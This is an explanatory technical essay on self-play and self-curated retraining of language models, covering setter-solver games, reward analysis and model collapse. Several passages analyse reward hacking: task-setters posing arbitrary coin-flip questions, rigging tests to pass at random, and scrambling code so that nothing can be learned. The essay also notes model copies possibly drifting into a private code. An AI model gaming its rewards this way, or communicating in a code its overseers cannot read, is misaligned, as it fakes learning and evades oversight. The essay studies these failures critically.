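Playing a board game produces new positions to train on, but a model that trains on questions needs a source of questions. In Absolute Zero, R-Zero and Language Self-Play, one player writes the tasks and another solves them. Both players usually start from the same model, and in some methods they remain one model with two prompts.

Let $s$ be the share of the solver's attempts that pass an outside check, and $m$ the share that give the most common answer. Let $V$ be the average score that a reward model gives to the solver's responses.

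| Method | Task-setter's reward | Solver's average reward | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | $1-s$, but 0 if $s=0$ | $s$ | Zero-sum in effect, except on tasks never solved |
| R-Zero | $\min(m, 1-m)$, less a penalty for repetition | $m$ | Opposed interests above $m = 1/2$, shared below |
| Language Self-Play, first version | $-V$ | $V$ | Zero-sum |
| Language Self-Play, full version | $-V + V_Q$ | $V + V_Q$ | Partly zero-sum, partly common-interest |

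Absolute Zero sets programming tasks and checks the answers by running code. The task-setter and solver have directly opposed interests on any task the solver sometimes solves, as in CompassPlay. The task-setter gets no reward when the solver never succeeds ($s = 0$), so it gains nothing by setting impossible tasks.

R-Zero has no outside check. Its solver trains on the majority answer, so its average reward on a question is $m$, the share of its answers that match the majority. When $m$ is above one half, the task-setter's and solver's rewards add up to one. When $m$ is below one half, both rewards equal $m$, apart from the repetition penalty, so both players gain if more of the solver's answers match the majority.

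*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* covers open-ended instructions, where a learned reward model scores the responses. In the zero-sum version, the task-setter is rewarded when those scores are low, so a KL penalty is needed to keep it from writing meaningless text. Some runs still degenerated. With one reward model, the solver began answering most queries in Python, whether or not that helped.

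The full version therefore adds a quality score $V_Q$ to both players' rewards. The starting model assigns this score on a seven-point scale, with two points for how clear the query is. Adding the same amount to both payoffs gives the players a shared interest in good exchanges, though they still compete over $V$. Because the starting model does the grading throughout, the standard for this self-reward doesn't change as the policy is trained.

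The researchers tested both versions with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge. Against the starting model, the zero-sum version won 40.1% of comparisons and the full version 40.6%, close to the 40.9% achieved by ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca, a set of instructions generated by another language model. The starting model wins only a third of comparisons with itself, and the rest are ties and losses. When self-play began from the model already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, the full version raised its win rate from 40.9% to 43.1%, while the zero-sum version lowered it to 40.0%. The full version's improvement was largest on a set of conversational prompts, where wins rose from 28.7% to 46.3%, but its performance declined on a set of typical chatbot queries.

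### Questions without an answer

R-Zero's reward is highest when the solver agrees with itself half the time. This is meant to favor questions at the edge of the solver's ability, but the solver can reach that level of agreement for other reasons. The rewards below leave out the repetition penalty.

| Question | Solver's answers | $m$ | Task-setter's reward | Answer the vote teaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
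| Easy | Right 95% of the time | 0.95 | 0.05 | Right |
| At the edge of its ability | Right 50%, errors all different | 0.5 | 0.5 | Right |
| Hard | Right 20%, errors all different | 0.2 | 0.2 | Right |
| Misleading | Right 20%, one wrong answer 50%, other errors all different | 0.5 | 0.5 | Wrong |
| Unanswerable | Two guesses, 50% each | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either guess |

A task-setter could write, "A coin lies under a cup. Answer 1 if it shows heads and 0 if it shows tails." If the solver guesses 0 and 1 equally often, the task-setter earns the highest possible reward. With ten attempts per question, chance variation reduces the average reward to about 0.38, but it has the same effect on a good question that the solver gets right half the time. The task-setter also earns more from the coin question than from a hard question with a definite answer.

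The solver then trains on whichever guess won the vote, and may come to give it every time. Once it always answers 1, the question no longer earns any reward, and the task-setter has to find another arbitrary choice to ask about. The solver can also win by giving the same answer to every question, as in the collapse under majority voting, which leaves the task-setter with no reward.

In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero's loop for five rounds with Qwen3 models, with one change: they trained the solver on the task-setter's answer instead of the majority answer. GPT-4.1-mini then checked the questions on which the solver's agreement was between 30% and 70%. It judged about 90% of them to be well posed but agreed with the supplied answer on only 29% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 32% for the 8-billion-parameter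 model. Wrong answers to sensible questions were therefore a larger problem than unanswerable questions, though GPT-4.1-mini may itself have been wrong about some of the harder questions.

A judge could in principle reject unanswerable questions, which a measure of agreement can't do. J-Zero adds a judge that learns alongside the task-setter and the solver. However, the payoffs change as the judge learns, and the other two players can learn to exploit the judge unless something outside the loop corrects it.

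### Winning without teaching

A task-setter can do well even when an outside check decides every attempt. Wei, Sun and colleagues show this for a game about software bugs in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2026, first released in December 2025). One model plays both roles. As task-setter, it explores a real code repository, finds out how to run the tests, inserts a bug and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal it. As solver, it is given the reverse of those test changes as a specification and tries to repair the code. Automatic checks confirm that the original code passes, that the bug makes tests fail, and that every altered file contributes to the bug.

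A task that fails these checks earns the task-setter −1. For a valid bug that the solver repairs in a share $s$ of its attempts, the reward is

$$r(s) = \begin{cases} -\alpha & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\\ 1-(1+\alpha)s & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.8$. This is Absolute Zero's reward, multiplied by $1+\alpha$ and lowered by $\alpha$, so for valid bugs it creates the same incentives.

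The reward seems to favour bugs that are almost impossible to repair. But the solver makes only $G = 8$ attempts, and a very hard bug will often survive all eight and incur the penalty. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the average reward is

$$R(p) = 1-(1+\alpha)p-(1+\alpha)(1-p)^G.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p^* = 1-G^{-1/(G-1)}$, which doesn't depend on $\alpha$. For eight attempts, $p^*$ is about 0.26, a little above the value of around 0.2 that Wei and colleagues give. With 64 attempts, it would fall to about 0.06.

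The task-setter's objective is therefore to keep the solver's success rate near $p^*$, which it can do without teaching the solver anything. The simplest way is to write a test that passes at random with probability $p^*$, whatever the solver writes. Requiring deterministic tests doesn't prevent this, because a test can compute a random-looking number from the text of the code. The same code then always gets the same result, but different repairs pass or fail unpredictably. If the original code has to pass, the test can include an exception for it.

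Fixing the tests doesn't help either if the task-setter can hide the random failure in the program itself and scramble the whole codebase until nobody can find it. The solver can't improve the code it receives, so its best response is to change nothing. Both players are then doing as well as they can, and training no longer produces useful skill.

A task-setter with less freedom can still get stuck on one kind of difficulty. It can set longer and longer multiplications, or chain together many familiar problems and require the solver to get them all right. If the solver succeeds on each problem 90% of the time, a chain of 13 lowers its success rate to 25%. When the solver improves to 95%, a chain of 27 does the same. The task-setter stays near its optimum without ever introducing a new type of problem.

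Wei and colleagues conclude that, unlike in chess, one should not push this game to its equilibrium. They recommend basing tasks on large, varied sets of real data and keeping the task-setter close to its original instructions. They also advise against training natural language through self-play unless the training stays anchored to human language, since two copies of a model may drift into a code that works only between them.

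These strategies are theoretical, and the paper's own training run did not come close to them. Over 150 steps, a 32-billion-parameter model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of real software problems. It stayed ahead of a model trained on human-written issues and tests in the same environments. In practice, the problem was that the task-setter mostly produced one-line changes when the prompt simply asked for bugs. Asking it to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes worked better.

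It is also unclear how much the competitive reward contributed. When the researchers ignored the solver's success rate and rewarded the task-setter only for passing the validity checks, the results were almost as good. They suspect that a single noisy success rate gives the task-setter too little information about what makes a bug hard. However, a solver trained only on bugs saved from earlier self-play runs did worse than one trained in the full loop. New bugs from the improving model, and practice at creating them, seem to have mattered more than the competitive reward.

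### Filtering tasks or grounding rewards

An outside check can decide which tasks the solver trains on, or it can score the solver's answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separates these two roles. In its game, the task-setter writes a Python program and an input, and the solver predicts the output. A filter on the tasks admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice.

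They also varied the rewards. A grounded solver earns a point for matching the program's actual output, while an ungrounded one earns the share of its 16 attempts that give the same answer. The task-setter earns one minus the solver's success rate, where success means matching the actual output if the task-setter is grounded and the output it claimed if it isn't. The table gives final accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base, which started at about 14% on Python and about 53% on the second task, which used a small artificial language in which every valid expression evaluates to a single integer.

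| Task-setter | Solver | Python, filter on | Python, filter off | Artificial language, filter on | Artificial language, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
| Grounded | Ungrounded | 67% | 0.2% | 63% | 38% |
| Ungrounded | Ungrounded | 67% | 0.7% | 60% | 18% |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | not run | 0.6% | not run | 58% |

On Python, accuracy collapsed in every run without the filter, while all the filtered runs learned. Without the filter, ungrounded solvers came to agree on wrong answers, with agreement close to 100% and accuracy close to zero within about 200 steps. Grounded solvers failed because the task-setter wrote programs whose output depended on chance details, such as the order in which Python stores a set, so a correct answer may count as wrong the next time the program runs. This can't happen in the artificial language, where grounded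 solvers stayed near their starting accuracy without a filter.

Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering tasks matters more than improving rewards. Their results support this for programs that can have ambiguous outputs. But the filter relies on the Python interpreter, which is an outside check, so the model in the successful ungrounded runs was not learning from itself alone. Stable outputs also don't guarantee that agreement leads to correct answers. Agreement did lead to them here, perhaps because the model's errors on clear programs were more scattered than its correct answers.

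Without the filter, an ungrounded solver collapsed into false agreement in fewer steps when its task-setter was grounded. Pu and colleagues explain that a grounded task-setter writes cleaner, more regular programs, which makes the solver's attempts converge more easily, but the solver's reward doesn't require them to converge on the right output.

The payoffs may also explain the difference in speed. When the solver's answers all agree but are wrong, the solver receives the maximum reward. The grounded task-setter does too, because the success rate is zero and this reward, unlike Absolute Zero's, makes no exception for tasks that nobody solves. An ungrounded task-setter can earn the same reward by claiming a false output, so it has less reason to search for programs that the solver really gets wrong. The evidence for the speed difference comes from two runs that ended at almost the same accuracy,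 and it isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

In further runs with both players ungrounded, the researchers let a fixed share of the failed programs through the filter.

| Failed programs admitted | 0% | 5% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on predicting outputs | 67.4% | 66.8% | 65.1% | 0.4% |

The first damage appeared only in the training data. At 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44, while test results barely changed. At 40%, accuracy on predicting outputs had collapsed, but this did not show in the average over several kinds of test, which was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%.

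The exact thresholds may be less reliable than they look in the table. In another run, the researchers kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of failed programs. By step 500, accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% under a strict filter. Admitting 5% from the start lowered accuracy by less than one point, so a 20-point drop from admitting the same share later is hard to explain unless results vary a good deal between runs.

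Even a perfect filter doesn't ensure a steady supply of new training tasks. Late in training, less than 1% of the task-setter's proposals entered the training pool. In the fully grounded run, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly as the solver practised on stored tasks, and stopped improving after about 440 steps.

### Repeated questions and early stagnation

Running out of new tasks can also reverse earlier progress. Li and colleagues found that with Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero's average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the score also peaked early but ended at 53.1, above its starting value of 49.2.

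R-Zero penalises repetition, but only between questions in the same batch, and it measures repetition by shared wording. A task-setter can avoid the penalty by returning to questions from earlier rounds, or by restating a problem about chickens and rabbits as one about cars and wheels. At the start of the comparison, GPT-4o judged 71% of new questions equivalent to earlier ones, and by the end this had risen to 84%.

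Li and colleagues describe this as cycling between types of question. Zero-sum games can produce such cycles, but a rising share of repeats isn't enough to show one, because a task-setter that settled on a single type would also produce more repeats. Showing a cycle would require tracking which types appear in each round and whether the solver forgets them between appearances.

Their remedy, R-Diverse, lowers the task-setter's reward when a new question is too close to any earlier one or to the earlier questions as a whole. To compare questions, a separate coding model turns each one into a short program for solving it, which removes most of the story wording, and a second model represents that program as a vector. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training set.

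With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for five rounds and reached 52.6. The share of repeated questions fell only from 59% to 53%, but the questions became harder. The solver from the first round answered 55% of that round's questions correctly and 41% of those from the fifth. Removing the whole memory component lowered the final score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing questions by their wording lowered it by 2.1.

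Vocabulary dropout limits the words the task-setter can use. For each batch of questions, Dineen and colleagues blocked a random 15% or 25% of the model's vocabulary, except for the tokens needed for formatting. A phrase that earned a high reward in one batch may be unavailable in the next, so the task-setter can't rely on a fixed template.

They found that the ordinary loop stagnates early. Most of the loss of variety happened between the first and second rounds, when the solver's average agreement on new questions also jumped, from 50% to 86% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 71% to 92% for the larger one. The questions had become too easy to be useful. The usual check for repeated wording didn't detect the problem, because its results hardly changed.

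At 8 billion parameters, blocking 25% of the vocabulary raised the solver's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 39.4 to 43.8. At 4 billion parameters, blocking 25% lowered the average from 38.3 to 36.5, but blocking only 15% raised it from 38.3 to 39.3. Smaller models may have fewer ways to express a problem when words are missing. The method also hurt performance when an 8-billion-parameter task-setter wrote questions for a 4-billion-parameter solver.

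### Learnable new information

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) offers a single explanation for these failures. According to Dineen and colleagues' summary, self-play stalls when the questions it generates no longer contain structure the solver can learn.

By this standard, useful questions are ones the solver can't yet answer reliably, but where practice on some makes it better at others. Difficulty and variety aren't enough. Questions about the coin under the cup can vary endlessly, and the solver will still be unsure of every new one because the right answers follow no pattern. Questions it has mastered do follow a pattern, but it has nothing left to learn from them. R-Zero's reward measures how much the solver's answers differ, and this number is the same whether or not the uncertainty can be reduced.

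Dineen and colleagues estimated the learnable content of the questions with epiplexity, a measure based on how efficiently a model can predict a sequence of data as it learns from it. By this measure, vocabulary dropout increased learnable content by about 35%. But the measure covers only the text of the questions, so a question can score high and still come with a wrong answer.

A closed loop can create learnable tasks because a model hasn't learned everything that follows from its existing knowledge. For example, running a program can reveal an output that the model couldn't have predicted. Wei and colleagues illustrate the limit by imagining a person who learns only from a Python interpreter. This person could learn every detail of the language but not what people have built with it, because the contents of real codebases don't follow from the rules of Python. Wei and colleagues therefore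 find it implausible that a loop with almost no outside data can keep improving a model in general.

### What each remedy takes from outside

| Remedy | Taken from outside the loop | Guards against | Doesn't guard against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running programs before admitting them | An interpreter | Tasks with no stable answer | Too few new tasks |
| Basing bugs on real repositories | Human-written code and its tests | Narrow, artificial tasks | A task-setter clever enough to rig the success rate |
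| A quality score from the starting model | A frozen copy of the model | Meaningless exchanges | Errors that the starting model already makes |
| Penalising similarity to past questions | A coding model and a model that compares programs | Returning to old types of question | Wrong or arbitrary answers |
| Blocking random words | Random numbers | Fixed templates | Wrong or arbitrary answers |

The last two remedies take few resources because they need no source of correct answers, but greater variety can reduce correctness. Blocking words while the task-setter wrote its questions lowered the accuracy of its own answers by about 7%. In the loop with 25% of the vocabulary blocked, GPT-4.1-mini judged 76% to 79% of the questions in the useful range to be well posed, compared with about 90% in the ordinary loop. At 8 billion parameters, blocking still had a net benefit because many more questions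 fell into the useful range. The final round produced 325 questions with correct answers instead of 163.

An outside check doesn't guarantee a better score either. Absolute Zero checks its answers by running code, but R-Zero scored higher on mathematics in Li and colleagues' comparison, 49.1 to 46.4 with the smaller model and 54.7 to 52.7 with the larger one. The difference may come from the subject matter, since R-Zero sets mathematics questions and Absolute Zero sets programming tasks. The comparison also used R-Zero's scores after three rounds, before its performance declined.

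Dineen and colleagues took the final questions from the 8-billion-parameter runs and kept only those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, which left 20% to 31% of each set. They trained a new 4-billion-parameter model on each filtered set. The average score over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.1 to 38.2 with questions from the ordinary loop and to 41.3 with questions from the loop that blocked random words. Varied questions were still more useful after most wrong answers were removed, but removing them required a stronger outside model.

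## Repeated retraining on selected outputs

Selection can also act between generations of models, when people publish the outputs they like best and the next model is trained on them. The image generator Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for each request, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the ones that users chose to enlarge. Although the next model only imitates the chosen outputs, without scores or rejected alternatives, the effect is close to training on a reward.

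### Choosing between two samples

Suppose a model gives the better of two possible outputs with probability $s$. To make each training example, a selector looks at two samples and keeps one. When the samples differ, the better output wins with probability $w$. It enters the new dataset if both samples are the better output, or if they differ and it wins:

$$s' = s^2 + 2s(1-s)w = s + (2w-1)\,s(1-s).$$

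If the better output starts with a share of 0.1 and wins 70% of comparisons, its share becomes $0.01 + 2 \times 0.09 \times 0.7 = 0.136$. A model that learns this dataset exactly starts the next round with the new share. The share reaches 40% after 5 rounds, 85% after 10 and 98% after 15, and keeps rising toward 1.

With any number of outputs, the rule is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = 2\,\pi_t(y)\,P(y \succ \pi_t),$$

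a discrete relative of the replicator equation. When the outputs are closely matched, it behaves like multiplicative weights with a step size of 2. It therefore also spirals outward if preferences form a cycle and the equilibrium uses every output.

Now let 20% of each new dataset come from the original data, in which the better output has a share of 0.1. The update becomes

$$s' = 0.8\,\big[s + 0.4\,s(1-s)\big] + 0.2 \times 0.1.$$

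Setting $s' = s$ gives $16s^2 - 6s - 1 = 0$, whose only positive solution is $s = 0.5$. The share rises from 0.1 and stops there. Other amounts of original data give different limits:

| Original data in each round | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final share of the better output | 100% | 88% | 76% | 50% | 15% |

Original data preserve variety by bringing back the worse output in every round. Whether this is desirable depends on whether the selectors are right. SPIN instead trains the model only toward its fixed dataset.

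### Rising reward and vanishing variance

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed the general case, in which a selector picks one of $K$ samples with probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. For two samples this is the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that, when the model trains only on selected outputs,

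$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^r] \ge \mathbb{E}_t[e^r] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^r]}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward the starting model can reach. The expected value of $e^r$ rises as long as outputs differ in reward, so it converges to its maximum and the variance goes to zero. In the two-output example, the bound guarantees that the better output gains at least 2.6 percentage points in the first round, and it actually gains 3.6.

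Repeated retraining on selected outputs converges to the starting distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward, provided that these have positive probability at the start. If two outputs tie for the highest reward and start at 10% and 5%, they end at two thirds and one third. Selection therefore removes differences in reward but keeps the variety among equally good outputs. It can't create an output that the starting model never produces.

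The number of samples, $K$, limits the speed of change, because an output's share can grow by at most a factor of $K$ per round. With two samples, an output that starts at one in a billion needs at least 29 rounds to reach one half. With very many samples, each round multiplies an output's probability by $e^{r(y)}$ and rescales. Ferbach and colleagues point out that $t$ such rounds are equivalent to one round of reward training with a KL penalty of $\beta = 1/t$, measured from the starting model. The equivalent penalty therefore weakens with every round, even though nobody has chosen to weaken it.

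When each round mixes in original data, the expected value of $e^r$ provably stays above its starting level. The distance from the original distribution is also provably bounded if original data make up more than $(K-1)/K$ of each round, which is more than half with two samples and more than three quarters with four. This threshold reflects the worst case, where selection multiplies an output's share by $K$ and mixing must offset that increase.

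These guarantees are weak in the example. With 20% original data, the bound on distance doesn't apply, and the guaranteed rise in reward is equivalent to less than 0.1 percentage points of share, while the actual rise is 40 points. The stabilising effect therefore extends well beyond the conditions of the theorem.

Their experiments with an image generator are consistent with this. The model was first trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and in each of ten rounds they kept 2,500 of 50,000 generated images for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model collapsed to aeroplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, the classes still grew more unequal, because the classifier was surer of some than of others. When two thirds of the training images were real, the class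 proportions stayed nearly even while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

### Corrupted selection

Selectors may make mistakes or have other motives. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that pays people to pick poor outputs on a rival's platform. In the paper's model, a share $\phi$ of selectors follows a false reward $\tilde r$ and the rest follow the true reward $r$.

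In the two-output example, suppose the dishonest selectors always pick the worse output when they can. The better output then wins $0.7(1-\phi)$ of comparisons. It still takes over, though more slowly, if fewer than two in seven selectors are dishonest, and it disappears if more than two in seven are.

Wei and Zhang express the general condition through the covariance between $e^r$ and $e^{\tilde r}$, which is positive when the false reward tends to favour the same outputs as the true one. With very many samples per choice, the change in expected true reward is exactly

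$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^r] - \mathbb{E}_t[e^r] = (1-\phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^r]}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^r]} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t[e^r, e^{\tilde r}]}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{\tilde r}]}.$$

A positive covariance guarantees improvement. A negative one removes the guarantee but need not stop the improvement, since the honest selectors may outweigh it.

The guarantee is also stated for small groups of samples, but it can fail there. For example, three equally common outputs could have $e^r$ values of 10, 1 and 6 and $e^{\tilde r}$ values of 1, 2 and 100. The covariance is positive, yet with two samples per choice and 90% dishonest selectors, the expected true value falls from 5.67 to 5.59. The covariance gives the extreme value too much weight, because in a choice between two samples, an output with an $e^{\tilde r}$ of 100 wins hardly more often than it would with 20.

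Original data limit the damage but don't reverse it. If 40% of selectors always pick the worse output and 20% of the data are original, the better output's share settles at 6.25%, below its original 10%. Wei and Zhang likewise conclude that adding real data isn't a sufficient defence.

### Selectors who change with the model

So far the selectors have kept their tastes throughout, but people may come to like what they are used to seeing. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, cite evidence that biased writing assistants shift their users' opinions. In their model, each output has a feature vector $\varphi(y)$ of length one, and the selectors' preferences form a vector $v_t$ of length at most one. The reward is the inner product of the two, multiplied by a sharpness $\tau$. After each round, preferences move part of the way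 toward the average features of the new model's outputs:

$$v_{t+1} = (1-b)\,v_t + b\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{t+1}}[\varphi(y)].$$

If retraining uses no original data, any output can be the basis of an equilibrium in which the model always gives that output and the selectors' preferences match its features. This resembles the self-reward game in which the judge copies the policy, except that here the judges are people.

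Wei and colleagues prove that an early leader locks in if no other output has the same features, the leader starts with nearly all of the probability, and the selectors' preferences start close to the leader's features. For outputs with unrelated features, $\tau = 1$ and two samples per choice, the theorem requires a starting share above 95%. If another output has identical features, selection can't separate the two, and the model may end with any mixture of them.

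Their summary, that even a slight advantage eventually dominates, is stronger than this theorem, but it holds in a simple case. There are two outputs with unrelated features, and the selectors start with no preference. If one output starts with a 51% share, the selectors' preferences drift toward it. This raises its share, which moves their preferences further. Neither change ever reverses, so that output eventually dominates, even if it is no better than the other. With $\tau = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, a small lead eventually grows by about 12.5% per round.

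Original data can break this loop. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough of it, the model and the selectors approach a single equilibrium from any starting point. The proof gives a very conservative estimate of how much is enough. It uses a bound on how sensitive selection is to the current model, which is about 139 for $\tau = 1$, so selected outputs would have to make up less than 1% of the data. Far less original data is enough when there are only two outputs. If the original data contain both equally, a single equilibrium exists once original data make up 20% of each round. At 10%, whichever output leads settles at about 87%.

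### Performative prediction and the stable-signal argument

This kind of feedback arises whenever a model changes the data that its successor learns from. In performative prediction, the field that studies it, a model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from using it, so retraining on those data gives the same model back.

According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), work from 2020 proved that retraining converges when the training loss is well behaved and the model's influence on the data is weak and smooth. If the influence is strong, a stable model can be computationally hard to find, and if it is discontinuous, there may be no stable model. However, a stable mixture of models always exists, and one way to find it is to average over the rounds of a suitable learning algorithm, as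 in the preference game.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the model's influence is strong. Suppose a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the videos with high predictions. Average watch time is then

$$\alpha f^* + \beta f_t,$$

where $f^*$ is the part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's quality, $f_t$ is the current prediction, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their strengths. Retraining with a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions gives

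$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

If $|\beta| < 1 + \delta$, the predictions converge to $\frac{\alpha}{1+\delta-\beta}\,f^*$. They have the wrong scale but rank the videos by quality. A large enough penalty ensures this however strong the positive feedback is.

Rescaling the predictions to a fixed length in each round also works. If $\theta_t$ is the angle between the predictions and $f^*$, Hardt proves that

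$$\tan\frac{\theta_t}{2} \le \left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\right)^{t}\tan\frac{\theta_0}{2},$$

unless the predictions start exactly opposite to $f^*$. When clicks depend 90% on the ranking and 10% on quality, the right-hand side shrinks by a tenth per round. Predictions that start at a right angle to quality come within 14 degrees of it after 20 rounds.

This result assumes that the model-independent part is not zero, that the two influences add together, and that each retraining reaches the exact optimum. For the final ranking to follow quality, the feedback must also be equally strong for every item. Suppose two videos have model-independent signals of 1.0 and 0.8 and feedback strengths of 0.5 and 0.7. Without a penalty, their predictions settle at 2.0 and 2.7, so the worse video ranks first. The stable signal may also reflect something other than quality, such as a constant preference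 for long answers.

Hardt also applies the idea to language models that train on a mixture of real text and their own output. If 20% of each round's data is fresh real text, the difference from the real distribution shrinks by 20% per round. If developers keep all the old synthetic data and add new data in the same proportions, halving the difference eventually requires multiplying the total number of rounds by 32. With no fresh data, an ideal model doesn't change.

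The synthetic text in this analysis is unselected, and selection can change the outcome. In the two-output example with 20% original data, the better output would return to its original 10% share from any starting share without selection, but selection holds it at 50%.

### From stable signals to self-judging

A self-judging model might seem to benefit from the same principle, since even a weak outside check is a signal that doesn't depend on the model. Consider a question with one right and one wrong answer. Let the reward be 90% self-reward and 10% outside check,

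$$r_t(y) = 0.9\,\log \pi_t(y) + 0.1\,q(y),$$

where $q$ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the log-odds $L_t$ of the right answer follow

$$L_{t+1} = L_{\mathrm{ref}} + 0.9\,L_t + 0.1.$$

The result depends on the reference policy:

| Reference policy | Final share of a right answer that starts at 40% | Starting share it needs to end ahead |
|---|---|---|
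| An even split | 73% | Any |
| The starting model | 4.5% | Above 47.5% |
| The latest model | 0% | Above 47.2% |

Hardt's conclusion applies only in the first row. His penalty pulls every prediction toward zero, so the starting model's influence fades and the stable signal remains. An even split has the same effect here, but it isn't practical for whole texts because nearly all possible texts are gibberish. The usual reference policies contain the starting model's preferences, which the self-reward then amplifies along with the outside signal.

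The comparison suggests that an outside check has most influence in close cases. A weak check can decide those, but it can't make the right answer win if the model already gives that answer a low probability. If the check carries half the weight instead of a tenth, and the latest model is the reference, the right answer wins from any starting share above 27%.

### Code models that filter their own training data

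In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) tested repeated selection on four code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a filter chose 5,000 of them, and the model trained on these for 3,000 steps.

One group of runs had no filter. Two outside filters applied fixed rules. One kept only programs that compiled, and the other kept only programs that were long enough and not too repetitive. Two self-filters used the model's own scores to keep the top quarter of 20,000 programs. One ranked programs by the probability the model assigned to them, and the other by how much more likely the model rated the label "good" than "bad".

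The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+ and then MBPP+, two sets of short programming tasks with unit tests. For each type of filter, it lists the filter with the best final HumanEval+ score.

| Model | Start | No filter | Outside filter | Self-filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1B | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
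| StarCoder2, 3B | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Code Llama, 7B | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

Every run ended far below its starting point. Song and colleagues conclude that stable retraining needs outside verification, but these scores don't show that outside filters work better. Three of the four models had their highest final HumanEval+ score with the good-or-bad self-filter, and two models did best on MBPP+ with no filter.

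The outside filters were also a weak test of verification, because they didn't check whether a program solved its task. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the compile filter raised the share of training programs that ran successfully from 33% to 90%, but the model still lost most of its ability. As with filters on self-made tasks, a filter's benefit depends on what it can detect. Unit tests on the selected programs would have been a stronger check.

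Song and colleagues prove that filtering has no effect if a model gives the same acceptance probability to everything it writes for a prompt. They call this rubber-stamping and use it to explain how self-review can fail. They report that acceptance scores rose while correctness fell, but higher scores don't have to be equal, as the theorem requires. The self-filter kept the top quarter of programs by rank, so it would still have selected some over others if all the scores had risen together.

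It is also unclear how much of the decline comes from the loop. Since an ideal model would not have changed without a filter, the unfiltered runs must have declined because of limited samples, the sampling method or the fine-tuning. Without a filter, SantaCoder's HumanEval+ score fell from 17.1% to 9.2% in the first round and to 7.3% over the next four, so most of the loss came before the model had trained on the output of a retrained model. Training on the same number of human-written programs with the same settings would show how much of the loss comes from the fine-tuning.

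Adding 5% fresh, verified code to a filtered run didn't help. The model kept 18% of its original score, compared with 25% without the fresh code. This doesn't contradict Hardt, since even under ideal conditions 5% fresh data would remove only 23% of the difference from real data in five rounds. The comparison may also be mostly noise, because the main results come from single runs. Song and colleagues also tested the effect of deliberately reversing some of the compile filter's decisions. The model kept 23% of its HumanEval score with none reversed, 4% with 5% reversed and 26% with 20% reversed.
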